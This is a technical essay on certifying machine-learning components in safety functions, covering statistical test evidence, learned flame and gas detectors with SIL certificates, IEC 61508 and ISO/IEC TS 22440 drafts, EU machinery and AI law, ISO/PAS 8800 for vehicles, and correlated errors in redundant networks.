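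Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some safety-critical systems were required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

Most process plants need only SIL 1 or SIL 2, where the argument is much weaker. For example, a burner rig can produce 299 flame losses in a week. Ladkin and Littlewood still see significant obstacles to relying on statistical testing alone at SIL 2 and above. For a flame detector, the main obstacle is probably showing that the tests represent conditions in the plant.

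### Prior evidence

One option is to combine the tests with what engineers already know. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. The simple formula gives 22, so the lower figure must depend on something besides the test results.

Suppose reviews and analysis give 90 per cent confidence that a program has no dangerous fault, and suppose that a program with such a fault would fail on one demand in 50. After 100 failure-free demands, the chance of a fault drops from 10 to about 1.5 per cent. The average PFD across both possibilities is then about 0.0003. Without the prior evidence, the same 100 demands would support only a PFD of 0.03.

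*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this reasoning to aircraft. Flight tests might provide 1,000 failure-free flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million. The tests cannot support confidence over that many flights, but together with the prior evidence they may support confidence in a small fleet's first six months. Six months without a failure would then support confidence in the next six months of a larger fleet.

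The 90 per cent confidence that the system has no dangerous faults is hard to justify for a learned detector. An assessor might have that confidence in a short program, but hardly anyone would have it in a large image network, which its own developers expect to make some errors. Without it, the calculation helps much less.

### Proof and exhaustive checking

If a network has few enough possible inputs, engineers can check every one, so the evidence doesn't rest on assumptions about sampling. A network that reads two transmitters, each with 4,096 possible values, has about 17 million input combinations, and an ordinary computer can run them all in minutes. Engineers can't do this for a network that reads a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, because there are more possible images than any computer could try.

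*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) develops a design for aviation that uses such a check. A neural network stores most of a large data table in compressed form, and a small lookup table lists the inputs the network is known to get wrong. A better network needs a smaller lookup table, but a large enough lookup table can make even a poor network safe. The paper compares several network architectures and matches the design to the European aviation regulator's objectives for machine learning.

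The method requires the correct answer for every input, so it suits compression, where a full table of answers already exists. Nobody could write such a table for a flame detector, which is the reason for training a network.

Formal proof can cover ranges of inputs without testing each one. TR 5469 describes proofs that a network's classification will not change if the input varies within given bounds, but says that large networks remain a challenge. Such a proof could show that slight noise will not change the detector's answer to a particular image, but not that the answer is correct.

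Developers can also base the safety argument on a simpler component. When a complex AI function needs the strictest automotive integrity level, Yang and Wang suggest pairing it with a monitor verified to a lower level, which they call a defensible route to certification. In a process plant, an assessor would still ask what reduces the remaining risk, since the monitor catches only the errors it was designed to detect.

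### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out a safety claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building an assurance case for a learned component. It has six stages: setting the scope, defining the safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces its own argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a check fails.

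Under AMLAS, developers justify their data on four grounds. For the flame detector, the images should come from the same camera model as the plant's (relevance), be labelled correctly (accuracy), include enough of each condition (balance) and cover everything the burner may do (completeness). The statistical test depends on largely the same conditions, so an assessor can look in the developers' justification for evidence of each one.

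*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLAS to controllers that learn by trial and error. A fixed data set doesn't make sense for these controllers, so the paper replaces it with plans for training, internal testing and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan. The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle with 48 range readings. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and keep the probability of a collision at or below 0.1.

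If each mission counts as a demand, a collision probability of 0.1 is only at the edge of SIL 1. The example shows how to organise the evidence but gives little guidance on obtaining enough of it for a demanding target. An assurance case for a SIL 2 flame detector would still need the 299 flame losses, or a good reason to accept fewer.

### Learned detectors that already have a SIL certificate

Neural networks have been used in certified safety equipment for years. The FL4000H, an infrared flame detector from General Monitors, uses one to tell flames from lightning, reflected sunlight, arc welding and hot objects. FM Approvals, a US certification body, first issued the detector's *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508* in 2009. The 2024 version declares it fit for use up to SIL 3 in low-demand service, with a PFD of 0.000024.

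The certificate covers only the detector's analogue output, so it applies to the sensor part of a SIF and not to the whole function.

The certified PFD of 0.000024 comes from hardware failure rates. Undetected dangerous failures occur at 1.28 × 10⁻⁸ an hour and, with a proof test every 90 days, contribute about 0.000014. Detected failures occur at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour and take four hours to repair, which adds 0.00001. These two contributions account for the whole PFD, so it does not include the chance that a working detector fails to recognise a flame.

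General Monitors' *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors* (2009) confirms that the reliability assessment is a failure rate prediction. Neither document states how often the network misses flames. To support a miss rate of 0.000024 by testing, General Monitors would need about 125,000 flame tests without a miss.

The detector's SIL 3 rating does not measure the neural network's judgement, though the detector may still be good at seeing flames. The certificate also covers the software part of IEC 61508. The same arithmetic reproduces the certificate's probability of failure on demand (PFD) for a combustible-gas sensor, so this omission is not specific to neural networks.

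A second product, the Observer-i, detects gas leaks with a microphone and a neural network that the maker trained on recordings of leaks and industrial noise. General Monitors' *Observer i Data Sheet* (2024) lists FM certification to IEC 61508 at SIL 3. The maker's newer FL5000 flame detector uses three neural networks, according to Envirotech Online's *The first high-performance flame detector is first in the industry* (2025).

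Each of these devices recognises one kind of signal. That is a much narrower task than using a whole plant's readings to determine when to shut it down, so their certificates are no precedent for a network that does this.

### Whether to let learning in

The case for learned safety functions is strongest where no single reading separates safe from dangerous. A pressure limit of 14 bar is easy to define, but a flame can look much like sunlight on hot metal. Control Global's *Flame detector stops false alarms* contrasts the trained FL4000 with detectors that rely on conditions fixed by an expert and are reasonably reliable only while those conditions hold. Fewer false alarms can also improve safety, because operators are more likely to trust the detector and less likely to bypass it.

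Microphones can detect gas leaks that ordinary gas detectors miss. A gas detector has to come into contact with the gas, and outdoors the wind may dilute the leak or carry it away. Supporters of learned safety functions also cite such leaks, and a press release in Offshore Technology presents the Observer-i as the answer because it responds to the sound of the leak. The advantage comes from the microphone, so an ultrasonic detector with a simple loudness threshold has it too.

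The network increases the detector's range in noisy places. According to the maker's figures, in the loudest surroundings the detector picks up a methane leak of 0.1 kilograms a second at 17 metres with the network and at 7 metres with the threshold, so the network covers nearly six times the area. This would be a substantial benefit if independent trials at real plants confirmed it.

Opponents of learned safety functions reply that a simple trip is easier to prove, and they are clearly right about this. If a pressure switch can detect the hazard, it seems hard to justify running hundreds of representative tests on a learned function and repeating them after every retraining.

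A sensor whose reliability is easy to prove may still be poor at finding leaks. A conventional gas detector, for example, may have an excellent certified PFD and still miss a leak because the wind carried the gas away from it. A fair comparison would expose both kinds of detector to the same realistic leaks and count the misses, including those that happen while the hardware is working properly. Neither the makers' figures nor the certificates provide that comparison.

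A plant can avoid much of the dispute by adding the learned detector to the conventional one and letting either of them trip the process. The conventional detector keeps its SIL, and the network cannot block it. The network then needs far less evidence. Detecting five out of five representative leaks that the conventional detector misses is enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the network catches at least half of such leaks. This arrangement would cause more false trips, which interrupt production and add the risk of restarting the process.

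## What IEC 61508's third edition, ISO/IEC TS 22440 and EU law say about machine learning

The edition of IEC 61508 in force, from 2010, does not ban artificial intelligence from safety functions, despite its reputation for doing so. The third edition went to its final vote in autumn 2026. Its drafts explicitly cover AI but leave the detailed requirements to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification still being written. EU law imposes separate duties for some safety components that use machine learning, including assessment by an outside body.

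### The 2010 entry on fault correction

Table A.2 of IEC 61508-3 grades techniques for designing software architecture by SIL. It lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4, and gives no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

People often ignore the last two words of this row when they cite it. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post from about 2018, treats it as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) describes AI as previously forbidden in the industry that IEC 61508 covers.

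Fault correction is a much narrower use. An example is an AI program in the logic solver that estimates pressure from temperature and flow when the SIS's pressure transmitter fails, so that the SIF can keep working. A neural network that monitors a burner and cuts off the fuel when the flame goes out is not correcting a fault, because it performs the safety function itself. The row also does not cover a learned controller outside the SIS or a language model that writes trip logic.

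The description of this technique in IEC 61508-7 is fairly positive. It suggests that AI could support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system", a passage that Analog Devices quotes as a hopeful sign. But the description assumes rules that engineers derive from the specification and check against it. A trained network has no such rules, so neither the encouragement in IEC 61508-7 nor the caution in Table A.2 fits it well.

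"Not recommended" is also weaker than "forbidden". Developers may still use the technique if they explain their reasons during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

The popular reading is still roughly right about the practical result. Other tables in IEC 61508-3 call for traceable requirements, coding standards and structural test coverage, which a large trained network cannot provide in the usual sense. Deleting the AI row would not remove these difficulties. KAN complained in 2022 that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI and that the revision then under way did not provide for it.

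The European standard for railway software has a similar table, with a row for AI and machine learning. According to *Railway Applications*, a planned amendment will state that the table is mainly for the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. TR 5469 marks the AI row in IEC 61508-3 as under review. Adding a similar note to IEC 61508-3 would prevent much of the confusion.

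### What the drafts of the third edition cover

By February 2025 the IEC committee had changed its approach. IEC's draft of Part 4, which contains the definitions, introduces "software technology classes" for AI that correspond to the classes in TR 5469. Existing standards are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no known adequate methods.

The scope clauses of the other two main drafts treat these classes differently:

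| Technology class | Draft of Part 1, general requirements | Draft of Part 3, software |
|---|---|---|
| I | Applies | Applies |
| II | Applies together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Applies, with no condition |
| III | Not included | Applies, with no condition |

A note in IEC's draft of Part 3 refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 but does not make either a condition. Read literally, the software requirements would therefore cover a class III network that the general requirements exclude. Part 3 is meant to be used only with Parts 1 and 2, so an assessor would have good reason to follow the narrower scope.

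The difference looks like a drafting mistake. Part 3 puts class I in one item and classes II and III in another, which makes little sense if the standard treats all three alike. The cross-references to definitions in Part 4 also differ, with Part 1 citing 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 and Part 3 citing 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In the draft of Part 4, 3.2.17 is unrelated to AI.

IEC's draft of Part 1 also says a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class. This is reasonable, since a processor fails at the same rate whatever it calculates. But it could mislead buyers, because a SIL 3 rating for a flame detector's hardware does not cover how often its neural network misses a flame.

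Apart from the scope clauses, the drafts add little about trained models. The foreword to IEC's draft of Part 3 limits all requirements on AI to references to external guidance. A new annex on "data driven systems" is only informative, and its headings are about how far engineers can configure a program, not about trained models.

A binding annex on off-line support tools may have more practical effect. These tools help engineers develop safety software but cannot affect it while it runs. A language model that drafts trip logic is one example. Under the annex, developers would classify each tool by how they use it, then gather evidence to justify their confidence in it. That evidence can include the tool's history of use, but providers replace language models so often that a long record with one version is unlikely.

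The draft definitions also distinguish direct from indirect verification of a tool's output. Verification is direct when an engineer reads the AI-written trip logic line by line, and indirect when the engineer runs it through a simulator, because the result then depends on a second tool.

### The final vote

IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026. Voting on Part 1 and Part 3 closed on 13 November. The registry entries for that stage list both parts as still in development and give no result. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association says it expects the third edition in early 2027.

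A final draft passes if at least two thirds of the voting committee members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. After that, normally only errors are corrected, so if the vote succeeded, the wording on classes II and III is already settled.

The public abstracts of the 2026 texts do not show whether the committee resolved the difference. Part 1's abstract still lists the clarification on AI among the main changes, but Part 3's does not mention AI, although the 2025 draft listed it first among the technical changes. The committee may have deleted the item, matched it to Part 1 or only shortened the list for the abstract.

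Until the text appears, developers would be wise to plan on the stricter version in Part 1, which requires TS 22440 for class II and provides no route for class III. A safety case that relied on the looser wording could lose its whole basis if the committee has corrected that wording.

### What ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to add

The three parts of TS 22440 cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. Only the first can specify what a developer must do. The AI subcommittee (SC 42) and the subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508 (SC 65A) are writing the series through a joint working group, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part.

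The guidance and examples cover the same three cases as TR 5469, plus AI that verifies safety functions, such as a model that generates test cases for the vessel's trip logic. They also cover, in general terms, how security threats can affect safety.

The requirements part has to replace the least helpful entry in TR 5469, the "appropriate set of requirements" for class II. For example, TR 5469 describes the double labelling of training images, but a developer is free to do something else. A requirement would oblige the developer to control labelling errors and show the assessor how they did it.

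Turning the specification's descriptions into obligations will not be enough unless it also settles the hardest questions: who decides between class II and class III, how to derive a permitted error rate from a SIL, and what counts as sufficient segregation. If it only requires developers to "consider" these points, two assessors could still reach opposite conclusions about the same flame detector.

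Comments on the committee draft of the examples closed on 10 April 2026 according to IEC, or 11 April according to ISO. A technical specification does not need the separate enquiry and final-draft votes that an International Standard does, so publication could follow fairly quickly if the committee agrees. But the examples can only illustrate requirements that are already settled in the first part.

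### If the standard comes out before the specification

If IEC publishes the third edition in early 2027 with the Part 1 wording, and the requirements part of TS 22440 is not ready, the maker of a class II flame detector could not show full compliance, because half of the requirements would not exist. The maker could certify the detector to the 2010 edition while certification bodies still accept that edition, try to justify classifying the detector as class I, or wait.

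An assessor might agree to use a draft of TS 22440 in the meantime. This would be useful preparation, but the requirements could change before publication, and a certificate based on a draft would be hard to defend after an accident.

Even after TS 22440 is published, it may be unclear whether it is binding. Under ISO and IEC drafting rules, a standard lists under "normative references" the documents whose content forms part of its requirements, and its scope clause cannot impose requirements. IEC's draft of Part 1 names TS 22440 only in its scope. The scope describes the contents as "additional requirements", but the foreword mentions only "external guidance". A maker and an assessor could therefore disagree, with the maker arguing from the foreword that TS 22440 is optional and the assessor arguing from the scope that it is binding.

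The draft also cites TS 22440 without a date, although it cites the 2024 edition of TR 5469. If the reference is binding, the latest edition applies, as is usual for undated references. The requirements for class II could then change while IEC 61508 stayed the same, so a certificate should state which edition of TS 22440 the assessor used.

Keeping the AI requirements in a separate document still makes sense. The second and third editions of IEC 61508 are about 16 years apart, a gap far too long for machine learning. A specification can change much sooner, and correcting requirements that prove impractical does not mean reopening the rules for relays and valves.

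### The route for a trained model under IEC 61511

The third edition will not immediately change the rules for a plant's SIS. The set of process-industry standards that IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contains the 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1 with its 2017 amendment. IEC 61511-1 cites the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 by date, so its references will still be to that edition until a revision or amendment changes them.

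IEC 61511 divides programming languages into three kinds:

- With a fixed programming language, the user can only set parameters, such as the measuring range of a transmitter.
- With a limited variability language, the user combines ready-made functions, for example in a ladder diagram or function block diagram.
- With a full variability language, such as C, the programmer can write almost anything.

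IEC 61511 has its own requirements for application programs written in the first two kinds of language. Anyone who uses the third kind, or who develops a device's built-in software, has to follow IEC 61508-3. Trained networks usually run as code compiled from a general-purpose language, so they fall under IEC 61508-3.

An engineer could try to avoid that route by building a small network out of function blocks, and the language rule alone would not prevent this. A network with two inputs, eight intermediate units and one output has 33 adjustable parameters and needs 24 multiplications, which a safety controller could carry out.

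However, IEC 61511 also requires the application program to implement the written safety requirements, and reviewers have to be able to check that it does. Nobody could trace each of 33 trained numbers to those requirements. Engineers could run the network on every combination of two transmitter readings and compare the results with a complete written rule, but if they had such a rule, they could program it directly instead of using the network.

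The more practical route is for a manufacturer to build the model into a detector and certify the whole device to IEC 61508. The plant would then change only a few settings, such as the delay before a trip, and would not program the network.

IEC 61511 also lets owners select some devices based on their record in similar service. For a learned detector, this record would have to come from the same version of the model in similar conditions and include enough real flame losses.

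An owner who trains a network and installs it in the plant's own SIS takes the hardest route. The owner would become a software developer under IEC 61508-3 and have to justify the data, the training and every later change, which few plants have the staff to do.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess their own products for most machinery, but not for the six categories in Part A of the regulation's Annex I, even if they follow every relevant standard.

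Two of the six involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machinery with such systems built in. A notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products, must examine the design, the individual machine or the manufacturer's full quality system.

The regulation does not clearly define "self-evolving". The term certainly covers a model that keeps learning after installation. It is less clear whether it covers a model whose parameters stay fixed after training, because that model's behaviour came from data but no longer evolves.

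The ordinary meaning of the words favours leaving fixed models out. The rule's purpose favours including them, because a fixed network can be as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning. Excluding them would also leave the rule very little to regulate, because hardly any functional safety assessor would accept a safety component that kept learning. TR 5469 allows learning during operation only where AI cannot affect a safety function. A manufacturer with a fixed model should therefore ask a notified body before deciding to self-certify.

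The regulation covers only part of a process plant. Machinery normally has linked parts, at least one of which moves, and a power source other than human or animal effort. A gas compressor qualifies, so a learned trip that stops it when its vibration becomes dangerous could be a safety component under the regulation. The example vessel has no drive, so it is not machinery and the regulation does not cover its high-pressure trip.

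### The EU AI Act

Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, places its strictest duties for permitted uses on "high-risk" systems. A safety component that uses machine learning can be classified as high-risk in two ways.

The first is through product law. The AI must be a safety component of a product under one of the EU laws listed in the Act, or be such a product itself, and that law must require assessment by an outside body. The list in the 2024 text includes machinery and pressure equipment. The meaning of "self-evolving" can therefore determine both who assesses a compressor trip and whether the AI Act treats it as high-risk.

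The vessel's trip could qualify through the Pressure Equipment Directive (2014/68/EU). The directive's "safety accessories" include devices that shut equipment down before it exceeds its permitted pressure. They usually belong to its strictest category, which requires a notified body's involvement. An overpressure trip that a manufacturer sold for such vessels would probably be a high-risk AI system if it used machine learning, even if the model never changed after training.

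The second way depends on where the AI operates. The Act lists safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The preamble gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example. The duties on these systems' developers are strict, but developers generally assess compliance themselves, without a notified body.

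The Act's general definition of a safety component is broader than the one functional safety engineers use, because it includes components that perform no safety function but whose failure endangers people or property. A learned pressure controller could meet this definition, although IEC 61511 treats it as part of the BPCS. For utilities, the preamble narrows the term to systems that directly protect people or infrastructure but that the infrastructure can function without. A controller that the plant needs for normal operation would then usually not count as a safety component.

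The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It does not set a maximum PFD, so a flame detector could have excellent documentation and still miss too many flames for SIL 2.

Under the Act's duty of human oversight, people should be able to override or stop a high-risk system where that is appropriate and proportionate. Applying this duty to a safety trip needs care, because an easy override could let an operator block a necessary shutdown, and some hazards develop faster than anyone can respond. The safest design would let the operator trip the process at any time but require a locked, time-limited bypass to block a trip.

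The Act is more permissive about planned learning than TR 5469. If the provider specifies future changes in advance and includes them in the first assessment, they do not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. This may reduce the legal work of retraining, but engineers still need to repeat the tests that support the SIL.

### Dates and gaps in coverage

The dates in the AI Act have been under revision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, with fixed final dates in case the standards were late:

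| Rules | Date in the original text | Final date in the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, as corrected | Not affected |
| AI Act, safety components in utilities | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Negotiators also revisited how the Act should apply to machinery. Manufacturers should check the dates and the list of product laws in the current consolidated text before relying on the 2024 version. High-risk systems on the market before the rules apply generally come under them only if their design later changes significantly.

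For process plants, the resulting coverage is uneven:

| Learned system | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor trip that keeps learning | Outside assessment | High-risk |
| Compressor trip with a fixed model | Depends on the meaning of "self-evolving" | Probably depends on the same question |
| Overpressure trip sold as a safety accessory | Does not apply to the vessel | High-risk if pressure equipment law requires outside assessment |
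| Pressure monitor that protects a public gas supply | Applies only if it is part of machinery | High-risk |
| Ordinary pressure controller at a chemical works | Normally does not apply | Normally not high-risk |
| Conventional trip program that a language model wrote | No special rule for learning | Probably not an AI system |

The largest gap concerns systems that operators build for themselves. The Pressure Equipment Directive does not cover equipment that users assemble on their own site and under their own responsibility, and many SISs are built this way. A chemical company that trained a network to trip its own vessel might therefore fall outside both high-risk categories, although a manufacturer selling the same function as a finished device would not. The company would still have a general duty under Seveso III to prevent major accidents, and inspectors could ask why it had departed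 from IEC 61511.

The EU AI Act adds duties for some uses of AI, but it does not change IEC 61508, and developers must still produce the evidence that a SIL requires. The Act therefore does not open IEC 61508 industries to AI, although *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* expressed the hope that it would and that this would help them become more sustainable.

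## ISO/PAS 8800 and road vehicles, where perception itself is learned

A process plant can usually keep machine learning out of its safety functions, because an ordinary instrument can measure the hazard. Car makers often can't, because a car that brakes for pedestrians has to recognise them first, and the programs that do this well are neural networks. In December 2024 ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which gives guidance for safety functions that depend on such networks.

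### Why a car cannot copy the pressure trip

The example vessel's trip needs only a pressure reading, which a transmitter supplies directly, but no instrument measures whether a pedestrian is present. A camera supplies a picture, radar measures distance and speed, and lidar measures distance using reflected laser light. Software has to work out from these data whether a person is there. A simple rule, such as braking for every object ahead, would stop the car for road signs on a bend.

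The protective action is also riskier in a car. If a car brakes hard by mistake on a motorway, the car behind may hit it, whereas a plant loses production if the vessel's shutdown valve closes by mistake. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats unnecessary hard braking as a hazard with its own safety requirement. The framework supported the approval of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere.

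Stopping may also fail for the same reason that made it necessary. If ice keeps a car from holding its lane, it also lengthens the car's braking distance.

Simpler driver assistance can still use something like a process-plant limiter. A lane-keeping system might steer too hard for any driver to correct, so designers cap the steering force with a conventional program that needs no camera. The driver can correct the milder errors that remain. When the driver is no longer watching, those errors go uncorrected, and safety depends much more on the perception system.

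### Errors without a fault

ISO/PAS 8800 covers three causes of unsafe behaviour in a vehicle's AI. In a pedestrian detector, they might look like this:

- Random hardware error: a memory chip corrupts one of the network's stored parameters.
- Systematic error: a programming mistake shifts every detected object half a metre to the left.
- Output insufficiency: everything works as designed, but the network mistakes a person carrying a large box for a parcel locker.

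ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with hardware faults and systematic errors. It treats the specified behaviour as safe, and engineers are expected to correct any departure they find. Werling and colleagues consider this unworkable for perception, because intensive testing will always find exceptions to a requirement such as detecting every pedestrian within 50 metres.

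ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, from a function's performance limits or from foreseeable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI. It applies to series-production road vehicles except mopeds, and it covers the trained model as well as the larger AI system around it. According to ISO, it focuses on machine learning but doesn't give details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

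ISO/PAS 8800 covers more than perception. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to improve performance, which falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 covers usage levels A1, A2 and C of TR 5469, although it does not use that report's classification itself.

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. These ratings lead to an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D (the strictest), or to "quality management" (QM), which means no ASIL applies. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) warn against treating QM parts as harmless.

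One example is a car that offers hands-off steering only on motorways. Its perception system could mistake a similar road nearby for the motorway, and the driver might accept the offer and let go of the wheel. This hazard is rated QM because the situation is uncommon and the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because someone could be hurt and the driver might not regain control. An unqualified pressure controller is similar in that it has no SIL but can still place demands on the SIF.

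### The life cycle of a pedestrian detector

Suppose a car maker develops a camera-based detector that triggers emergency braking. The car maker analyzes the vehicle's hazards under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies once that analysis has assigned safety requirements to the AI.

The engineers first turn those requirements into measurable properties. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop, plus whatever it travels before the brakes act. If it starts braking only 15 metres from a pedestrian, it will hit them at about 30 km/h, which is still dangerous but much less so than 60. Late braking can therefore reduce harm, whereas a pressure trip that acts too late to stop a vessel from bursting has failed completely. Werling and colleagues measure the distance at which a sensor detects an object, instead of recording only whether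 it was detected, because that distance affects how severe a collision is.

Abbaspour and colleagues show how to derive further requirements, using as an example the module that recognises whether the car is on a suitable road. Its accuracy must not fall by 1 per cent or more in moderate rain or with a noisy camera image, and must not differ by more than 2 per cent between types of area. Similar limits could apply to how much more often a pedestrian detector misses people at night than by day, or people in wheelchairs than other pedestrians.

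Such numbers need checking against each other. The same example requires at least 99 per cent of classifications to be correct and allows no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the module classifies the road five times a second, it produces 180,000 results in ten hours. The 99 per cent rule would allow 1,800 of these to be wrong, so only the ten-hour limit offers much protection.

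The next step is to specify the data. ISO/PAS 8800 links each safety requirement to the data requirements that support it, in both directions. If the detector must recognise wheelchair users after dark, the data specification must require such images. A reviewer who finds only a dozen in the dataset can then trace the shortage to the safety requirement it puts at risk.

ISO's draft of August 2024 lists design measures such as redundant channels, detection of inputs unlike the training data, and calibration of the network's confidence. It also lists saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced a decision. A map might show that a pedestrian detector responds mainly to zebra crossings and could therefore miss people who cross elsewhere.

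Verification covers first the network, then the software that prepares its images and processes its results. Validation then checks whether the requirements make the car safe with the detector installed. Testers can deliberately look for conditions in which the detector fails. In one of Yang and Wang's simulated runs, a low sun dazzled the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector missed a clearly visible pedestrian in 12 consecutive frames. Safety analysts would then consider whether more training images with glare could solve the problem or whether the car needs another kind of sensor.

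This evidence goes into an assurance argument, which is the core of ISO/PAS 8800. ISO explains that the uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptable risk. Each project therefore has to make its own case. This is sensible for a young technology, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgment, so two car makers could both follow ISO/PAS 8800 and accept quite different miss rates.

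After release, the maker collects data from the road, re-examines the argument periodically and approves any retrained model again before cars use it. If the data show a problem in one place, such as a tunnel entrance, BMW's framework lets the maker switch the system off on that stretch of road.

A monitor in the car can catch some errors as they happen, but it has only the sensor data to work with. Yang and Wang propose a new rule to catch the mislabelled pedestrians that their monitor missed: a real pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". A simulator can check this rule because it has a record of what each object is. Checking it on the road, where no such record exists, would require a second, reasonably independent source of information.

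### How ISO 26262 uses independence

Under ISO 26262, freedom from interference means that a fault in one element cannot spread to another and violate a safety requirement. For example, a crash in the music player must not overwrite the braking program's memory. Independence is stricter because it also requires that no common cause can make both elements fail.

Independence allows designers to split a demanding requirement between two elements with lower integrity levels. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives examples of splitting an ASIL D requirement between two ASIL B elements, and an ASIL C requirement between an ASIL A element and an ASIL B element. The two elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to meet the original requirement alone.

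Perception channels fail the last condition because each one occasionally misses something. In a simplified version of BMW's design, camera, lidar and radar each have their own neural network, and the car brakes if at least two of the three request it. The vote would stop an error in any single channel from affecting the car, but Werling and colleagues still keep each channel at the original integrity level because none can meet the requirement alone.

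The vote still makes testing far more practical. In one scenario, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. This happens about once in 50 hours of driving, and the system is allowed to miss at most 5 cases in 10 million. Showing this for the whole system would take about two million successful trials.

Werling and colleagues estimate a channel's miss probability as (misses + 1) / (trials + 2). If three channels each completed n trials without a miss and their errors were independent, the chance that at least two would miss the same vehicle is roughly:

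3 / (n + 2)² ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷, so n ≈ 2,450

A test track could accommodate 2,450 trials, but the result depends heavily on the channels being independent. If one in 800 of a channel's misses had a cause that also blinded a second channel, those misses alone would use up the whole allowance. Such a cause is easy to find, because radar and lidar both have trouble telling stationary objects from the background, and the vehicle in this scenario is stationary. Werling and colleagues address this by testing the channels in the specific scenario and including shared influences in their risk model.

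If the car braked whenever any single channel triggered it, misses would be even rarer, but every false detection would stop the car. A plant can often accept extra false trips in return for more protection, but a car on a motorway is much less able to accept false stops.

### Shared errors between neural networks

Two networks that take input from the same camera have even more in common. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often pairs of small networks made mistakes on the same images. They used one data set of handwritten letters and another, CIFAR10, of photographs of animals and vehicles. A correlation of 0 would mean the errors were unrelated, and 1 would mean they always coincided.

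The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 for networks that shared training data and 0.57 to 0.66 for networks with separate data. Changing the network's design or its starting values made almost no difference. If both networks have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong in this share of cases:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Applied to the measured averages, the formula gives:

| Images and training | Error rate of one network | Correlation | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, with the correlation |
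|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, same data and design | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| Letters, separate data and design | 10.4% | 0.58 | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| Photographs, same data and design | 27.7% | 0.73 | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Photographs, separate data and design | 33.7% | 0.65 | 11.4% | 25.9% |

Separate training lowered the correlation but also made the networks less accurate. The two effects cancelled out for the letters, while the pair became worse for the photographs. Safety depends on how often both networks miss the same pedestrian, so a low correlation is not a good goal by itself.

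These were simple networks from 2021 with high error rates, so the percentages are weak evidence about a modern car. The formula still applies to better networks. If two networks each missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and the correlation was only 0.01, both would miss about 11 in a million, compared with one in a million if they were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate that proving a low enough correlation would take about as much data as testing the combined system directly, which removes the main advantage of redundancy.

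Giving the networks different inputs worked better. Networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions shared fewer errors, though still too many to count as independent. Camera, lidar and radar data differ more than these views do, so networks that each use a different sensor may share even fewer errors.

More capable AI systems still tend to fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured failures of AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than recognise images. Two agents running on the same model both failed on 36.3 per cent of missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on only 14.6 per cent. Agents running on models from different vendors shared fewer failures, but these were still strongly linked.

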